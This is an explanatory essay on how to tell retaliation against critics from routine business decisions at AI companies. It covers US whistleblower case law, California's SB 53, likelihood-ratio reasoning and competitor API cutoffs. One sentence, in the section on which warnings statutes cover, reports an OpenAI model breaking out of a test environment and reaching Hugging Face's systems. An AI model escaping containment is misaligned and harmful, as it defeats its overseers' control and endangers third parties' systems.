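# Telling retaliation from ordinary business conduct in AI companies' treatment of critics

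## Critics, companies and what counts as retaliation

Retaliation is action a company takes against someone because they criticised it or reported a concern. The company might revoke the critic's account, end a contract, send a legal demand, dismiss them or disadvantage them in some other way. AI companies also do these things in the ordinary course of business, so it can be hard for outsiders to tell retaliation from a routine decision.

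Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic revoked its rival OpenAI's API access in August 2025 after finding that OpenAI engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. API access had let OpenAI use Anthropic's Claude models from its own software. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust", and the three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

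Anthropic cited its terms of service, which list forbidden uses and the company's right to end access. OpenAI cited its policies on handling sensitive information. These rules may fully explain the companies' decisions. They may also be pretexts, meaning stated reasons that are not the real ones, or a company may have had mixed motives, with both a legitimate and a punitive reason for the same decision. The evidence needed to tell which is true depends partly on what the company did and partly on what it means to act "because of" criticism.

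### Four levers

An AI company can act against a critic through model access, contracts, legal process or employment. Each also has ordinary uses unrelated to criticism.

Companies end model access to enforce their terms, stop fraud or abuse, and keep competitors from copying their products. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit reverse engineering and using its models to build competing products, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. But critics often do things that resemble prohibited uses. A researcher who wants to show that a model gives dangerous answers has to try to elicit them, and in the company's logs that work can look like an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about how to describe OpenAI's use of Claude. After the alleged breach, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the access served industry-standard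 benchmarking and safety improvements.

Outside evaluators, consultants, data suppliers and recipients of research grants have contracts with AI companies. Companies end these contracts when a project finishes, a budget shrinks, the work disappoints or the contractor breaks confidentiality. Non-renewal is especially hard to interpret because the company only has to do nothing. A contract can also deter criticism before anyone has spoken. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for stronger protections, recounts that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The ordinary business purpose of such a clause is to stop departing staff from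 damaging the firm's reputation, which is very close to suppressing criticism even when the company has no particular critic in mind.

Legal process includes lawsuits, letters threatening them, and subpoenas. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a company can serve one on people who are not parties to its lawsuit, usually to get evidence for the case. A company may sue to recover trade secrets or to answer a false and damaging statement. Whether or not the company wins, the recipient has to pay lawyers, spend time responding and disclose correspondence. Many US states have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant have a suit aimed at protected speech dismissed early.

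A company has the most direct power over critics it employs. Most US jobs are "at will", so the employer may end them for any reason, or for none, unless a statute or contract forbids that reason. Many dismissals are for poor performance, misconduct or redundancy. At AI companies, dismissals for leaking confidential information need particular scrutiny, because staff who raise safety concerns often have to rely on information that the company regards as secret. For example, an email warning an outside evaluator about a safety problem can also breach company policy.

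### What "because of criticism" can mean

On the strictest reading, a company acted because of criticism only if criticism was its only motive. On a looser reading, criticism must be a but-for cause, meaning the company would not have acted without it. On the loosest, criticism need only be a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision, even if other factors would have been enough on their own.

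Suppose an engineer writes a memo accusing the company of skipping safety tests and, two weeks later, copies confidential test results to a personal laptop. The company dismisses the engineer for the copying. Internal emails show that the manager thought the copying was serious, but also that the memo influenced the decision. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the company retaliated, because they may use different tests of causation. If retaliation must be the sole motive, the dismissal doesn't qualify, because the copying was also a real reason. If the memo must be a but-for cause, the dismissal was retaliation only if the company would have kept an engineer who copied the files but wrote no memo, for example because it normally gives a warning for copying. If the memo only has to be a contributing factor, the dismissal was retaliation regardless of how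 the company normally treats copying.

The most useful evidence for the but-for question is how the company treated a comparator, someone who did the same thing but had not criticised the company. Often no close comparator exists, because AI companies are young and many of their roles are unusual. An outside observer then has to estimate from less evidence what would have happened without the criticism.

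Motive and effect also need separate proof, because a company can frighten critics by accident. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement over safety, ABC News reported. Their colleagues could be frightened even if, as OpenAI says, the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Sayidali and colleagues go further and argue, about an earlier dismissal at OpenAI, that the near impossibility of proving retaliation is itself a message to everyone still at the company. That is a reasonable concern about how staff respond to uncertainty, but it isn't evidence of why the company acted. A company may also set out to punish a critic who then becomes louder and better known. Fear among critics is a harm worth measuring whether or not the company intended it.

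### How US courts test a dismissal

Employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone, so courts usually have to infer motive from the circumstances. Courts handle this uncertainty with burdens of proof, which are rules about which side must prove what, and how convincingly.

One widely used framework comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a job-discrimination case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973. Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, writing for the Supreme Court of California, set out how courts had adapted it to whistleblowers:

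1. The employee makes an initial case by showing a protected report, a later adverse act and a causal link between them.
2. The employer produces evidence of a legitimate reason. At this stage it does not have to prove that the reason was the real one.
3. The employee must then prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

The facts of *Lawson* show where this becomes difficult. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint displays in a chain of home-improvement stores. By Lawson's account, a supervisor ordered him in 2017 to tint slow-selling paint to shades that no customer had ordered, so that the stores would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor that he would not take part. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop the practice, but left the supervisor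 in charge of Lawson's evaluations. Lawson had also been missing sales targets, and his evaluation scores had dropped sharply. PPG put him on a performance plan and dismissed him some months later, on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss.

A federal trial court applied *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG without a trial, because Lawson had not produced enough evidence that the performance problems were a pretext. But PPG could have held his complaints against him even if the performance problems were real. As Kruger explained, *McDonnell Douglas* dates from a time when courts generally presumed that an employer had a single reason for its decision, either lawful or unlawful. The test works poorly when an employer had more than one reason.

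The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). A school board had declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio station about a memo on staff dress and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Court required the teacher to show that protected speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor in the board's decision. The board could then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway, which lawyers call the same-decision defence. *Mt. Healthy* is a First Amendment case about a public employer, so it does not bind a private AI company, but the test California later adopted for whistleblowers has a very similar structure.

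Employees who complain about discrimination face a harder rule. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person claiming retaliation under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, must prove that the complaint was a but-for cause of the adverse act, meaning that the employer would not have acted without it. The employer does not have to prove that it would have acted anyway, so the employee loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

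California's rule for whistleblowers is much more favourable to the employee. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of law, and section 1102.6, added in 2003 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, sets the burdens of proof. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, which California juries are told means "highly probable", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Kruger held that this framework, and not *McDonnell Douglas*, governs claims under section 1102.5, both at trial and when a judge decides whether a case should go to trial. An employee with a poor record can therefore win without showing that the record was a pretext.

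Suppose a jury finds that a report played a substantial part in a dismissal, but also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the employer would have dismissed the employee anyway. Under *Nassar* the employee loses, because the chance that the report was a but-for cause is only 40 per cent. Under *Mt. Healthy* the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, but it also wins because it needs only to pass 50 per cent. Under section 1102.6 the employee wins, because 60 per cent falls well short of highly probable. At 95 per cent the employer would probably win under all three. Courts do not attach exact percentages to these standards, but the outcome can depend heavily on which side has to prove its case and how convincingly. An employee who wins under section 1102.6 has proved that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not necessarily that they would have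 kept the job without it.

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or securities violations, has nearly the same structure. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant reports that he had to certify as his own views. UBS dismissed him about a month after his second complaint. A jury found for Murray, and UBS argued on appeal that he should have had to prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A whistleblower has to prove that the report was a contributing factor, but does not have to separately prove animus, or ill will. Treating someone worse because of a protected report is enough. For the employer's defence, the Court compared the whistleblower with an otherwise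 identical employee who had not made the report. This is in effect an ideal comparator, though the Court did not use that term.

This matters beyond the securities industry. A manager who bears a critic no grudge may still remove the critic because the criticism makes a partner or a regulator uneasy. Under *Murray*, the lack of a grudge is no defence. The U.S. Supreme Court used "retaliatory intent" to mean ill will. Kruger wrote that liability under section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent, but this doesn't contradict *Murray* because the two courts used the phrase differently. An intention to treat the employee worse because of the report is still part of the claim, as Justice Alito stressed in a separate opinion in *Murray*.

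How large a part the report must play is less settled. The trial judge in Murray's case had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. When the case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the court rejected that wording over one judge's dissent and threw out the $903,300 award (*Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). It held that the report must actually have caused the dismissal or helped to cause it. The majority gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblowing has affected how the company carried out the dismissal, but that does not show that it helped to cause the dismissal. By the same reasoning, finding a critic's name in a company's legal correspondence does not by itself show retaliation.

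On 24 November 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). That left courts using different wording. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has described a contributing factor in much the same broad terms that the Second Circuit refused to allow in a jury instruction. Kruger quoted that description with approval.

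### Which warnings the statutes cover

These tests apply only after an employee has done something that a statute protects, and much criticism of AI companies does not qualify. As Kruger summarised it, section 1102.5 covers an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a breach of a law or regulation, and who reports it to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover a post on social media, or a warning to a superior about a model that is dangerous but legal. If a company openly dismissed someone for either, that would be retaliation in the ordinary sense of the word, but the employee might still have no claim under the section.

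California has since added to the framework with SB 497, in force since January 2024, which creates a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of protected activity. The presumption is in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers the reports that section 1102.5 protects as well as other conduct, such as wage complaints. The employer can rebut it with evidence of a legitimate reason, so it mainly spares the employee from having to establish an initial causal link. It does not make timing strong evidence of motive. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable the timing is if the act was retaliation than if it was not, which is called the likelihood ratio.

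SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and includes whistleblower rules that divide the burden of proof in the same way as section 1102.6. These rules protect fewer people than advertised. The law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may well not be covered. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The danger must also be extreme. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, although the law separately protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53.

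Chuck Grassley and five Senate colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would prohibit employment discrimination against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would protect warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even where no law has been broken. They illustrate the gap in current law with the OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen the risk and told a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person.

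In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time covering contractors as well as employees. Both measures were still proposals in August 2026.

### Critics outside the company

A journalist, academic or nonprofit that loses access to a model has far less legal protection. US law generally leaves a private company free to choose its customers and partners. A business may not, however, turn people away on grounds such as race or religion, and competition law occasionally limits a dominant firm's refusal to deal. The law does not normally stop a company from refusing someone for criticizing it.

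The First Amendment does not help critics here either, because it restrains the government and not private firms. If a state agency cancelled a contractor's agreement over a critical article, the contractor could bring a constitutional claim, and the agency might have to show that it would have cancelled even without the article. If an AI company did the same, the contractor would usually have no such claim, even if the company openly gave the article as its reason.

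A critic can still sue under the contract if the company broke its own terms, for example by ending a fixed-term agreement early without cause. But terms of service often let the company suspend or end access at its discretion, in which case it may not need a good reason. In California every contract carries an implied duty of good faith, though courts are reluctant to let it override an express right to terminate. So a pretext that could cause an employer to lose a retaliation case may have no legal consequence when the critic is a customer.

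Outsiders are somewhat better placed to defend themselves when the company uses legal process, because a judge has authority over that process from the start. Someone who receives a subpoena can ask the court to cancel or narrow it, and someone who is sued may be able to invoke an anti-SLAPP law. Judges don't ordinarily review a company's decision to cancel an account or not renew a grant.

Outsiders' weaker position also limits what anyone can find out. An employee with a viable claim can use a lawsuit to demand emails, personnel files and records of how the company treated other people, but a researcher who has lost API access and has no legal claim can't. The public then usually has only the company's explanation, the critic's account and whatever the timing and written terms suggest.

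## The kinds of evidence that bear on motive

How strongly a fact points to retaliation depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fact if the company retaliated divided by its probability if the company did not. A fact with a ratio of 10 is strong evidence of retaliation, and one with a ratio of 0.1 is equally strong evidence against it. A fact with a ratio of 1 doesn't help, however suspicious it looks. Many facts that are consistent with retaliation are just as consistent with routine enforcement.

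The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US job-discrimination law, issued guidance in 2016 on recognising retaliation against employees. The evidence it describes includes suspicious timing, hostile statements, better treatment of comparable employees, and explanations that are false or keep changing. No single kind of evidence is essential, and several weak pieces may be enough together. Most of this reasoning also applies to revoked accounts and cancelled contracts.

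A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government, in which the AI company was the critic, shows how a court weighs such evidence when it can read internal emails and memos. Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal in public. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic could bring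 a First Amendment claim only because its opponent was the government, but the same kinds of evidence would bear on a private company's motive.

### Timing and knowledge

Critics often point first to how soon the company acted after the criticism. How much this shows depends on how likely the company was to act in that period anyway. Suppose half of all retaliatory revocations come within nine days of the criticism, and ordinary revocations fall at random through the year. If a critic publishes one report a year, about 2.5 per cent of ordinary revocations would fall in the nine days after it, so a retaliatory revocation would be 20 times as likely as an ordinary one to come that soon. If the critic publishes every month, about 30 per cent of ordinary revocations would come within nine days of a report, and a retaliatory one would be less than twice as likely to do so.

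Ordinary revocations of access aren't randomly timed, however. A company may first learn that a researcher broke its terms by reading a report of how the researcher got dangerous answers out of a model. It would then be likely to revoke access quickly whether it was retaliating or enforcing its terms. The order of events can also mislead, because an employee who expects to lose their job may complain first.

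In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the leading US case on timing, a school district employee sued her employer on 1 April 1997. Nine days later, her supervisor told a union official that she was considering transferring the employee, and the transfer went ahead in May. But the employee did not serve the lawsuit on the district until 11 April, and the supervisor swore that she had not known about it before then. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer need not suspend a plan because an employee has sued, and that carrying on with it was "no evidence whatever of causality".

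The employee had also filed a discrimination charge 20 months before the transfer. The Court said that this gap by itself suggested no causal link. When timing is the only evidence, the two events must be "very close" together, and the Court cited decisions in which three or four months was too long. An appeals ruling quoted in Pospis Law's *Title VII Retaliation Claim Properly Dismissed; Temporal Proximity Not Shown* (2025) applied the same rule to disciplinary charges that came 13 months after a complaint. According to *Timing Isn't Everything*, an article in the SMU Law Review, after the 2013 *Nassar* decision several courts stopped accepting close timing alone, even at the first stage of a case.

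A long gap doesn't rule out retaliation, because the chance to punish someone may take time to arise. The EEOC cites a case in which a jury found that a hospital had dismissed a doctor because of a lawsuit he had filed five years earlier. Years before the dismissal, one of the decision-makers had threatened that the doctor would never work there again if he sued, and the hospital had not disciplined other people for the same conduct.

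As *Breeden* shows, even a very short gap between criticism and a company's action is weak evidence of retaliation if the decision-maker did not know about the criticism. But under the "cat's paw" theory, an employer can still be liable when someone with a retaliatory motive influences a decision-maker who is unaware of that motive. At an AI company, for example, a policy manager who resented a report could refer its author's account to an enforcement team that had never heard of the author.

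Proof that the company did know is much weaker evidence, because companies leave alone many critics they know about. In one of the EEOC's examples, an office manager asks on social media for a good discrimination lawyer, and her managers see the post. The company later dismisses her for unauthorised overtime and repeated breaches of finance procedures. It had already disciplined her in writing for these breaches and enforced the same rules against other staff, so her claim fails even though management knew about the post.

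### Comparators and selective enforcement

Suppose a company's terms of service forbid automated bulk queries, and a critic admits to making them. The company revokes the critic's key, citing the queries. But if it knows that 200 other customers do the same and has left them alone, the queries don't explain why it acted against this one. This is selective enforcement, which means applying a valid rule to some people while overlooking the same breach by others. The critic's breach entitled the company to act, but the company may still have acted only because of the criticism.

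The EEOC illustrates this with a saleswoman with an excellent record. Shortly after learning that she gave evidence for a colleague's harassment claim, her employer dismisses her for swapping a shift without 48 hours' notice. She broke the rule, but staff commonly swap shifts on the same day and the company has allowed it. That tolerance, together with the timing, could support a finding of retaliation.

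A fair comparison is between the critic and people who did the same thing on a similar scale and with a similar history. "Violating the usage policy" can mean one careless prompt or a month of attempts to extract a model's training data. The company must also have known about the other breaches. Critics who publish their methods are easier to catch than customers who keep quiet, so a company that acts on every breach it finds may still act against critics unusually often.

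Where no comparator exists, the critic's own earlier treatment is a partial substitute. Judge Lin noted in the Northern District order that Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government had given the company a high-level security clearance and praised its work. The department raised no concern about a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. This evidence is weakened by a change in the department's policy. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which ruled out restrictions the department had previously accepted.

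### The stated reason and the procedure

A specific reason, such as that an account sent two million requests through a resold key in March, is useful because other people can check it against the company's logs. "You violated our policies" is much harder to disprove. Vagueness is still weak evidence of retaliation, since fraud teams avoid revealing how they detect abuse and lawyers often advise companies to say little. It is stronger evidence if the company normally gives other customers details.

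A changing reason is usually more revealing. The EEOC mentions an employer that first attributed a dismissal to staff cuts, then to a mutual decision and finally to a breach of policy. In the Anthropic case, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael declared on 17 March that the company might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation, though Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk that a future version of the model might be unsafe. Lin treated the change as a sign of pretext.

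The EEOC acknowledges that explanations can also change innocently, for instance when an employer discovers more information. At an AI company, the first explanation may be a standard message from a support team that has not seen the full investigation. A later explanation that adds detail is less suspicious than one that contradicts the first. Even a false explanation does not prove retaliation, because the company may have been hiding something else embarrassing, such as a security failure or a shortage of money.

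Departures from procedure need similar care. A company that normally warns customers and hears appeals, but does neither for a critic, may have decided on the outcome in advance, or it may have faced an urgent threat. Written rules don't always reflect normal practice. The saleswoman's employer followed its written rule exactly, which was suspicious because it usually ignored that rule. Young companies may have no settled practice to depart from.

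The government followed an unusual procedure in the Anthropic case. Hegseth announced the designation on social media before officials had made the findings that the law required. One business day later, Michael wrote the memo justifying it, although the department's rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official and Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The record contained no discussion of less drastic measures. These facts are good evidence that the decision came before the analysis, but they do not establish why Hegseth made it, because an official who sincerely thought Anthropic dangerous might have been just as hasty.

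### Breadth and later conduct

An act that goes well beyond the stated problem suggests that the company had another aim. If a company says that a researcher misused one API key, revoking that key fits the stated reason better than closing the accounts of the researcher's whole department. Judge Lin made this point in March when she temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. Her ruling, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, said that the government "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. The measures covered contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, as well as agencies with no role in national security.

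But a broad measure can be cheaper and safer than a precise one. Security teams often close linked accounts because abusers move from one to another. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a similar argument in September 2026 when it upheld a separate order that excluded Claude from the department's supply chain under a different statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority thought the department could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by its main contractors.

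A company's response after the critic fixes the stated problem can be a good test of motive. For example, a company that objected only to bulk queries should be willing to restore access when they stop. If it restores access for other customers who stop but not for the critic, the queries were probably not the whole reason. The test works less well when the stated problem is lost trust, which a critic can't easily repair. A company may also restore access because of bad publicity, in which case the restoration is weak evidence of why it revoked access.

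In the Anthropic case, both sides relied on the government's later conduct. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought it would not have kept negotiating with a company it really believed might sabotage its systems. The email seriously undermines the stated reason, but it is much weaker evidence of the real one, since the government might have used the designation to force better terms. Lin found evidence against that possibility in one of the government's filings, from which she inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by accepting the department's terms.

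### Internal messages and admissions

A message in which the decision-maker gives criticism as the reason is the strongest evidence an observer is likely to find, because such a message would be very unlikely if the decision were routine. The EEOC cites an employer that told an employee while firing them that their deposition had been "the most damning" to its case. The government came close to such an admission about Anthropic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" in his announcement. Lin called the memo's references to Anthropic's public stance direct evidence that speech was a substantial motive.

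Hostile words are weaker evidence when the speaker did not make the decision, or when they show only that the critic annoyed people. In another EEOC example, managers admit to being "mad" at an employee who has filed a discrimination charge. The employee's claim still fails because the employee had repeatedly broken safety rules, and management had warned before the charge that this could lead to dismissal. Lin distinguished an earlier case on similar grounds. In that case, talking points accompanying a presidential order contained hostile remarks, but an appeals court found them insufficient because the government would have issued the order anyway. A lack of incriminating messages is also hard to interpret, since careful managers may not write them and outsiders rarely see internal messages.

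Courts can disagree about motive even with a full set of documents. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit agreed Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found, by two votes to one, that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. That ruling does not directly contradict Judge Lin's, because the two concerned different orders and statutes. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the department had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, while Lin looked mainly at how Anthropic had aired the contract dispute publicly.

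The timing does not show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the department's terms or to his criticism of them. He did both in the same public statement on 26 February, and the government acted the next day, which was also Hegseth's deadline for accepting the terms. A quick response was therefore likely in either case. The memo and the announcement are better evidence that the criticism mattered, because they contain complaints about Anthropic's public conduct as well as its terms.

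### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine evidence of different strengths. In its odds form it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of retaliation before one considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*), so odds of 1 to 19 are a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. If several pieces of evidence are independent, one can multiply their likelihood ratios together.

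In an invented example, a company revokes a researcher's API key nine days after the researcher publishes a critical report. Suppose that retaliation explains 1 in 20 revocations of critics' keys, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. The timing is four times as likely if the company retaliated as if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. This is lower than the 20 calculated earlier for a critic who publishes once a year, because the report also alerted the company to a possible breach. The company then changes its stated reason, which has a ratio of 3. It also gave no warning, but it often gives other customers none, so that ratio is only 1.5. An investigation then finds that the company had cut off 40 customers for the same usage, none of whom had criticised it. This is five times as likely if the company was enforcing a rule as if it was retaliating, so the ratio is 0.2.

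| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of retaliation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Revoked nine days after the report | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Stated reason changed | 3 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| No warning | 1.5 | 18 to 19 | 49% |
| 40 non-critics cut off for the same usage | 0.2 | 3.6 to 19 | 16% |

Three suspicious facts raise the probability of retaliation from 5 per cent to about 49 per cent. The evidence about other customers then lowers it to about 16 per cent, still roughly three times the starting figure.

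The ratio of 0.2 depends on facts that a company might not volunteer. It is reasonable if the 40 were most of the non-critics who used the model in this way. If the company knowingly let 4,000 others continue, it acted against only about 1 per cent of these non-critics, and selective enforcement remains a serious possibility. It also matters when the 40 were cut off, since a company expecting scrutiny could make its decision look routine by cutting off other customers after the dispute began.

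The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds. If they were 1 to 4, the same evidence would give 82 per cent before the discovery about other customers and 47 per cent after it. Nobody has good figures for how often AI companies retaliate, and publicised cases are a poor guide because routine revocations seldom make the news. Two people could therefore agree on every piece of evidence and still reach quite different conclusions. The arithmetic is most useful for finding where they disagree, and it doesn't justify much confidence in an exact percentage.

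### When multiplying the ratios goes wrong

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each explanation. If the revocation was ordinary, learning that the reason changed must not make a missing warning more or less likely, and the same must hold if it was retaliation. This condition often fails. For example, a company rushing to deal with a suspected attack may skip the warning and also give a first explanation that it later has to correct.

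Suppose the company gives no warning in 90 per cent of retaliatory revocations and 60 per cent of ordinary ones, which is where the ratio of 1.5 came from. Suppose also that ordinary revocations with changing reasons are mostly rushed, and that 90 per cent of revocations in this group come without a warning. If the figure for retaliatory cases is 90 per cent whether or not the reason changes, then once we know that the reason changed, a missing warning is equally likely in both kinds of case, and its ratio drops from 1.5 to 1. The three suspicious facts then give odds of retaliation of 12 to 19, a probability of 39 per cent rather than the 49 per cent given by simple multiplication.

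The same caution applies to the Anthropic ruling, in which Lin counted the rushed process, the procedural defects and the contradictory positions against the government. Haste could have produced all three. Other evidence is more obviously dependent. The timing in the example has a ratio of 4 only if someone who influenced the decision knew about the report. If nobody did, the ratio falls to about 1. Five news articles that rely on the critic's account count as one piece of evidence.

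The calculation also leaves out decisions made both to punish criticism and for ordinary reasons. One solution is to use three possibilities instead of two: criticism played no part, it played a part but the company would have acted anyway, or the company would not have acted without the criticism.

In another invented case, these possibilities start with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. An internal email then shows a manager celebrating the critic's departure. Suppose such an email would turn up in 1 per cent of cases where criticism played no part, and in 30 per cent of cases under each of the other two possibilities. We multiply each starting probability by the chance of the email, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives about 23, 38 and 38 per cent. The chance that criticism was a contributing factor is now 77 per cent, but the chance that it was a but-for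 cause is only 38 per cent. More emails like this one would not help distinguish the second possibility from the third, because the manager would be equally pleased in both. Evidence about comparators could distinguish them.

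## Anthropic's 2025 cutoff of OpenAI and other cutoffs between competitors

AI companies sometimes cut off rivals for commercial reasons unrelated to criticism. These cases are a baseline for judging whether a company has treated a critic unusually. In the best-known case, which became public on 1 August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access.

### How OpenAI used Claude

OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was systematically comparing it with its own models, according to WIRED reporting that The Decoder summarised. The comparisons covered coding and creative writing, as well as prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, which test how a model responds to requests it should refuse or treat carefully. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5 at the time.

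Anthropic's terms forbid building competing products or training competing models unless Anthropic expressly approves. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesperson, called OpenAI's use of Anthropic's coding tools "a direct violation" of the terms. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, defended the testing as standard practice. According to Crouse, OpenAI said it had used the API for benchmarking (measuring models on the same set of tasks), not to work on its own code.

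Both accounts could be accurate. An engineer who finds that Claude writes better code than a draft of GPT-5 has run a benchmark, but has also learned what to fix before the launch. The clause doesn't define the line between measuring a rival's product and building a competing one. Nulty didn't say in the statement how heavily OpenAI had used Claude or what it had done with the answers, so outsiders can't tell which part of the testing Anthropic objected to.

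Anthropic had a commercial interest to protect. Anyone who can query a model in bulk can train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that most AI vendors' terms prohibit distillation but that legal experts consider the practice a grey area. A vendor that can't count on winning in court must rely heavily on its contracts and its power to end access. Nulty did not accuse OpenAI of distillation, but a company worried about it might reasonably be strict with a rival that was testing Claude systematically.

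The two companies' statements show little sign of retaliation. Neither mentioned any criticism of Anthropic. Wong called the decision disappointing but said that OpenAI respected it and had not restricted Anthropic's access to OpenAI's API in return. If the alleged breach was a pretext, Anthropic most likely wanted to slow down a competitor just before a major launch. Its explanation would then be misleading, but the cutoff still wouldn't be retaliation.

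### Windsurf and xAI

Anthropic's treatment of two other companies supports the commercial explanation. In June 2025 it cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing capacity and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

Companies rarely cite competition so openly. Kaplan's remark also came before the dispute over OpenAI's own use of Claude became public, so Anthropic did not invent its concern about supplying OpenAI to justify the August decision.

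Anthropic's restriction on Windsurf ended after OpenAI's planned purchase of the company fell through. Windsurf's executives moved to Google, and the rest of the business merged with Cognition, another maker of AI coding software. Cognition then announced that Windsurf again had full access to Claude. One would expect this if Anthropic's objection had been to supplying OpenAI.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost access to Claude inside Cursor, an editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. In a leaked memo, xAI co-founder Tony Wu attributed this to a new policy that Anthropic was applying to all its major competitors. Wu was passing on Cursor's explanation, so the memo is second-hand evidence. If that explanation is right, Anthropic was enforcing a general rule, and a rival that had criticised Anthropic would find it hard to argue that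 the criticism led to its cutoff.

When one rival cuts off another soon after being criticised, the timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because rivals criticise each other so often that almost any cutoff will follow some recent criticism. In early 2026, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called one of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaigns "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune (March 2026). Commercial events are more informative. Windsurf lost access after news of a possible takeover, and OpenAI lost it shortly before a product launch.

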